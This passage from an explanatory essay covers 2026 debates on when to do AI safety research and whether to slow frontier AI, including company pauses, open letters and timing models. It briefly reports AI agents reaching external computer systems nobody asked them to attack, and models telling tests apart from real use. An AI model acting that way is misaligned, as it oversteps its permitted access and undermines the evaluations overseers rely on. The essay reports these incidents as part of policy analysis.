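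Both reviews were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. They mainly lacked judgement. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the papers were not good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

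Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the same question his own way. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued that AI is a normal technology, were both on the team, so the result suited their views. But the team published the reviews and repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways. It also asked 12 collaborators for predictions beforehand. They gave a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and they were wrong.

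The two studies fit Carlsmith's distinction quite well. Opus 4.8 found better methods than experienced researchers had proposed when it had a number to raise, but it did poorly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. Deferral therefore looks reasonable for repairing known, measurable faults, but much less so for identifying faults and working out how to measure them, which people did before the Anthropic agents could start. Somebody who invents a good test for a new danger is doing work that the agents of 2026 could not be relied on to do, and that later agents will need.

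These conclusions could soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their experiment with newer models, and an agent with better judgement would strengthen the case for leaving safety work until later.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments also have to decide whether to act now or wait until they know more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which 96 experts helped to write, warned that policymakers would often have to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances "without having a large body of scientific evidence available". The experts called this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In the 2026 edition of the international report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave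 people exposed to serious harm.

The 2025 edition, for example, was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that was significantly better at programming and scientific reasoning than any earlier model. Bengio added a note saying that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach.

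Waiting does not guarantee better evidence. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that testing models reliably before release had become harder, because models more often distinguished a test from real use. A government that waited a year for clearer test results might have found the new results harder to interpret.

Acting too early is a more serious risk with laws than with research. A bad law can last for decades, and companies will organise themselves around it, whereas a useless research project usually ends when its grant runs out. Someone can therefore be cautious about regulation because of the evidence dilemma and still want safety research to start at once, particularly since some of that research would supply the missing evidence.

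Older arguments for waiting tended to assume that evidence would emerge on its own as AI improved. The California report explored ways to produce it deliberately, through public disclosure by companies, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful incidents. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international group of researchers likewise wanted AI developers to report more of what they know. Governments can require such reporting without first settling how dangerous AI is. But incident reports mainly cover harms that have already happened, so they are of limited use to people worried about an irreversible first disaster.

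### Planning without a date

In 2014 Toby Ord planned around the median dates from a poll of researchers. In "Broad Timelines", his 2026 essay for Forethought, he argued against planning around any single date. Well-informed people disagree so much, he wrote, that anyone with a narrow forecast must assume that most of the others see less clearly.

Even forecasters known for short timelines are very uncertain. Ord's example was Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who had estimated when AI would match top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. He thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance that AI would reach that level by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord converted the forecast into American presidential terms, which gave 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the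 one after that and 24% for later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

Ord compared a minister who picks the most convenient forecast to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. The mayor can't ignore a 20% chance of an eruption next year just because experts also think it may not happen. For AI, Ord recommended putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, since the world would then be least prepared. This agrees with the direct version of Cotton-Barratt's model. Ord thought that governments and universities were putting too little effort into preparing for early arrival, while people who already worked on AI risk might be putting in too much.

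Ord wanted that second group to take slow projects more seriously, such as founding research fields, training students and building organisations. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what that meant. Hundreds of people now work in it. Ord guessed, without giving a calculation, that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time, even allowing for the chance that AI comes first.

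His view of direct research had also changed. In 2014 he had advised leaving most of it until later, largely because of nearsightedness. In the Forethought essay he wrote that direct work was more valuable now because safety work was probably more neglected than it would be later. The two positions are compatible, because by 2026 researchers had powerful systems to study. But if automated researchers soon do large amounts of the work, the advantage of working now will last only for the kinds of research they do badly.

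Ord expected the uncertainty about dates to last almost until transformative AI arrived. Anyone who waits for the dates to become clear, and counts on automated researchers to make up the lost time, is therefore relying on a short window like the one in the invented example. In an interview with Robert Wiblin posted in August 2026, Ord still gave 2038 as his median, but he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. If it arrived in nine months, a team that wanted trustworthy automated researchers for the last six would have three months to build them.

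## 2026: AI companies and their staff ask for more time

In 2026, after decades of argument about when safety research should start, staff at the companies building the most advanced AI systems were asking whether it could finish in time and, if not, whether anybody could slow the development of those systems. In February, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew an earlier promise to slow development alone if necessary.

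### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, also treats this as a commitment to pause.

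In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked people who wanted to act later to say in advance what they would do and when. Anthropic did roughly that, using levels of AI ability instead of dates, so its experience is a useful test of waiting for agreed signs before acting.

Anthropic (2026) reported mixed results when it replaced the policy on 24 February. The company had built better filters against weapons-related requests because of its commitments, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

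The company had also hoped that the world would clearly see the dangers before models reached the higher thresholds, and that governments would then coordinate. Instead, governments acted slowly and prioritized competitiveness. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, so the signs were of some use to a developer willing to act on weak evidence, but they did much less to persuade anyone else.

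Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not yet happened. Semafor reports a blunter explanation from an executive, who said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

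Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations. If it had a highly capable model and a clear lead, it would wait until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed its lead was significant. If every competitor with such a model had strong safety measures, Anthropic would wait until it matched them. It did not promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners would probably be greatest.

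A pause by one of several evenly matched companies would give the world little extra time. But a promise to pause can be useful even if nobody ever has to keep it, because staff know that the next model depends on the safeguards being ready. Anthropic credited its old policy with this effect. It now relies partly on published safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments" and will grade itself on. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

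### "Pacing the Frontier"

By the end of the summer, AI agents at several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had reached external computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison gives a later count of 1,324. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. So did Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Jan Leike. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reports that Leike signed too.

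The signatories were worried about AI that automates AI research. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, pointed out that they were asking for preparation to coordinate, not for anyone to change pace immediately.

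The signatories asked for much less than those of the 2023 pause letter, although many of them knew much more about unreleased systems. It is also hard to call OpenAI's chief scientist an outsider who doesn't understand the technology, which was a common reply to earlier warnings.

Their request also concerns a different lead time, the years governments might need to agree on how to check one another's AI research. Governments would therefore have to start before knowing whether they would want to slow that research. This is preparatory work in Toby Ord's sense, and it keeps its value fairly well if AI methods change.

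Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both cooperated. The comparison fits if a company always gains by continuing at full speed, but a company that expected to lose control of its next model would have a reason to stop even if others didn't. The government had already restricted access to some finished models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' findings. The signatories, however, were worried about how fast companies develop new models.

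### "An extra year or two"

Amodei went further on 12 September and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the OpenAI incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet's computing power and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation to support this fear.

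He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

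In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he considered the models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He wrote that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels, and they used the time well, they could greatly reduce the risk.

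This is Ord's point about nearsightedness, applied to slowing development instead of starting research. The right time for each can differ. The bacteria comparison goes too far, since a suggestion in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose lead author in 2016 was Amodei, later helped companies train chatbots. But a worldwide pause would cost much more than research on weak systems.

The "year or two" is harder to assess. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted to spend the time on better-run operations, alignment, testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The list is sensible, but it doesn't show how long the work will take. A few days earlier, Pachocki had also expressed worry without giving a schedule. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his view that no laboratory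 had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

Amodei's main competitors responded favorably. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and Elon Musk said that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said the details needed working through, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Admitting evaluators doesn't itself slow development, though they can report whether a company keeps a promise to slow down.

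The US and Chinese governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed the proposal as a Cold War tactic. Both positions were less rigid than they sounded, and by November Amodei had applauded a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that recommended steps similar to his evaluators.

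### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their own work. The table shows how things stood in early December 2026.

| Company | When | What stopped | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August, for a little over two weeks | Training of GPT-6 Astra | Over; a limited release followed in September |
| OpenAI | September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI referred to it in the past tense |
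| Anthropic | November until at least January | Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, of its next model | Still in force |
| Anthropic | Announced on 30 November | General release of new frontier models | In force until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse |
| Anthropic | The first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier | Use of that model in research on future models, except for safety work | In force as an experiment |

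OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei announced Anthropic's measures in a second essay on 30 November. He said no incident had prompted the training delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

Google did not join in. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile but detailed article, counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November.

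Anthropic did spend some of its time on safety. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and started training sensitive models on isolated computers. Much of this work is valuable because it makes models harder to steal or misuse, but it will not necessarily show anyone how to align more capable models.

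Moving staff to safety research can speed up work that a team can divide. If the remaining problems require many steps that must be done in order, only delaying the model will help.

Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and Amodei acknowledged in a note that it would recover part of the lost time. That part could be large. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, describes an estimate by METR, which had inspected Anthropic's internal data. METR thought the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase came from help from AI.

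In the February policy, one threshold for the strictest safeguards was a model's ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. METR's comparison uses a different baseline and covers only some tasks, so it doesn't show that any model had crossed the threshold, but it does suggest that Anthropic was approaching it or had already reached it.

### How much time the measures would buy

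Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He was judging the delay by how far it might set Anthropic back against its competitors. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long it would postpone dangerous systems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave a median of two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect.

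The figure is presumably so low because research continues while training is delayed. A training run that starts six weeks late can use the better methods developed in those six weeks.

Lifland thought a waiting period would do more than delaying a training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked Congress for a law that would stop companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models during its first 60 to 90 days. AI development speeds up when each model helps to build the next. A waiting period would delay every round of this process, so the delays would add up, whereas a late training run would delay it only once.

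Under generous assumptions about how widely the rule applied, Lifland estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept its voluntary 14-day period throughout, he expected delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges and depend on an uncertain model of how AI speeds up research. If they are roughly right, the proposed law at its initial length would achieve less than half of the shortest delay Amodei wanted.

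Amodei also wanted the authorities to be able to extend the waiting period and to block the training of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. These powers could provide more time, depending on how the authorities used them.

Lifland thought even a year or two would be too short. He believed that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, despite companies' hopes of using AI to speed up safety research. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he thought the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

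Both men thought safety research was urgent and wanted to slow AI down. They disagreed mainly about how much time the remaining work needed, which neither had measured. Timelines for AI mattered less in this dispute than in the one between Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, because here both sides expected very powerful systems soon.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman tried to avoid the need for a date by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with the ability to monitor what their models do. If every developer complied, it would hardly matter how long the safety work took.

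They suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. The measure is precise, but a model that predicts text well is not necessarily dangerous. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Pachocki also admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, and that OpenAI specified no penalty for a company that ignored the limits.

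### The cost of waiting

Nick Bostrom warned in 2014 that people facing an intelligence explosion were like children playing with a bomb. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may become available, but the patient may die first. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could find cures for all diseases and reverse ageing.

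He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Suppose that people have 40 more years to live on average without it and 1,400 with it, which is roughly how long they would live if everybody kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

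Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. With a constant death rate, a 40-year life expectancy means that 2.5% of people die each year. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 2.4 percentage points. This threshold is lower if the launch is likely to fail anyway, because those who die waiting then lose less. The next table applies this rule using Bostrom's life expectancies, with invented figures for the risk.

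| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 10% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 30% | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1 year | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast, as Bostrom also found. If the risk starts at 10%, the median researcher's estimate in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the best wait is 1 to 1.6 years when research removes at least 30% of the remaining risk each year. Amodei asked for about that long. If research removes only 10% a year, the best choice is not to wait. The case for slowing down therefore depends on how productive safety research is as well as on how dangerous AI is.

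However, the constant death rate of 2.5% a year makes short waits look more harmful than they are, because most people alive today will not die for decades. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, the best wait for a 10% risk that halves every year rises from 1.6 years to about 3.4.

Bostrom also considers only the interests of people who are already alive. Anyone who gives weight to future generations could accept a very long delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, as he showed in 2003. For people already alive, waiting usually becomes more attractive if they care less about the distant future, but it becomes less attractive if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

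For many values of these quantities, Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. His advice fits Amodei's view that slowing down is most useful when there are powerful systems to study. But the incidents of 2026 happened during companies' own tests, so a pause that begins just before deployment may come too late to prevent some harm.

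### Who would profit from a slowdown

Amodei published his November essay eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised a record $81 billion. A slowdown might suit a newly listed company. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with only 27% going to serve paying customers and the rest to training, research, free users and other uses. Cutting training would save only part of that 73%, but investors might well like a company that spent less on developing new models and sold more.

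Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out. The rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because that same day a broker recommended the shares and the company joined an important stock index.

Slowing down also has commercial costs. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that the companies' pledges worried some of their business customers. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed near $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November. The newspaper's sources blamed the cool reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. A company that needs impressive new models to increase its sales would lose by slowing down alone, but might gain if its rivals slowed down too.

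Critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks in 2025, had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while people were debating AI rules openly and with great suspicion of the industry. Amodei wanted the law to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would protect small firms, but he left the exact boundary to a regulator. Opponents of a slowdown had financial interests too. Jensen Huang, who disagreed with Amodei and Altman, heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that new models need.

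The proposals don't show whether the companies were motivated by safety or profit, because either motive would lead a company to want rules that also bind its rivals. Sacrifices that a company makes alone are better evidence, and a six-week delay and a halt to releases were real but fairly modest ones. Jacob Coxon gave up more by resigning from Anthropic in September, shortly before it went public. He resigned because he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade.

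The companies also had a legal reason to involve the government. If competitors agreed among themselves to slow down, a court might treat them as a cartel. OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.
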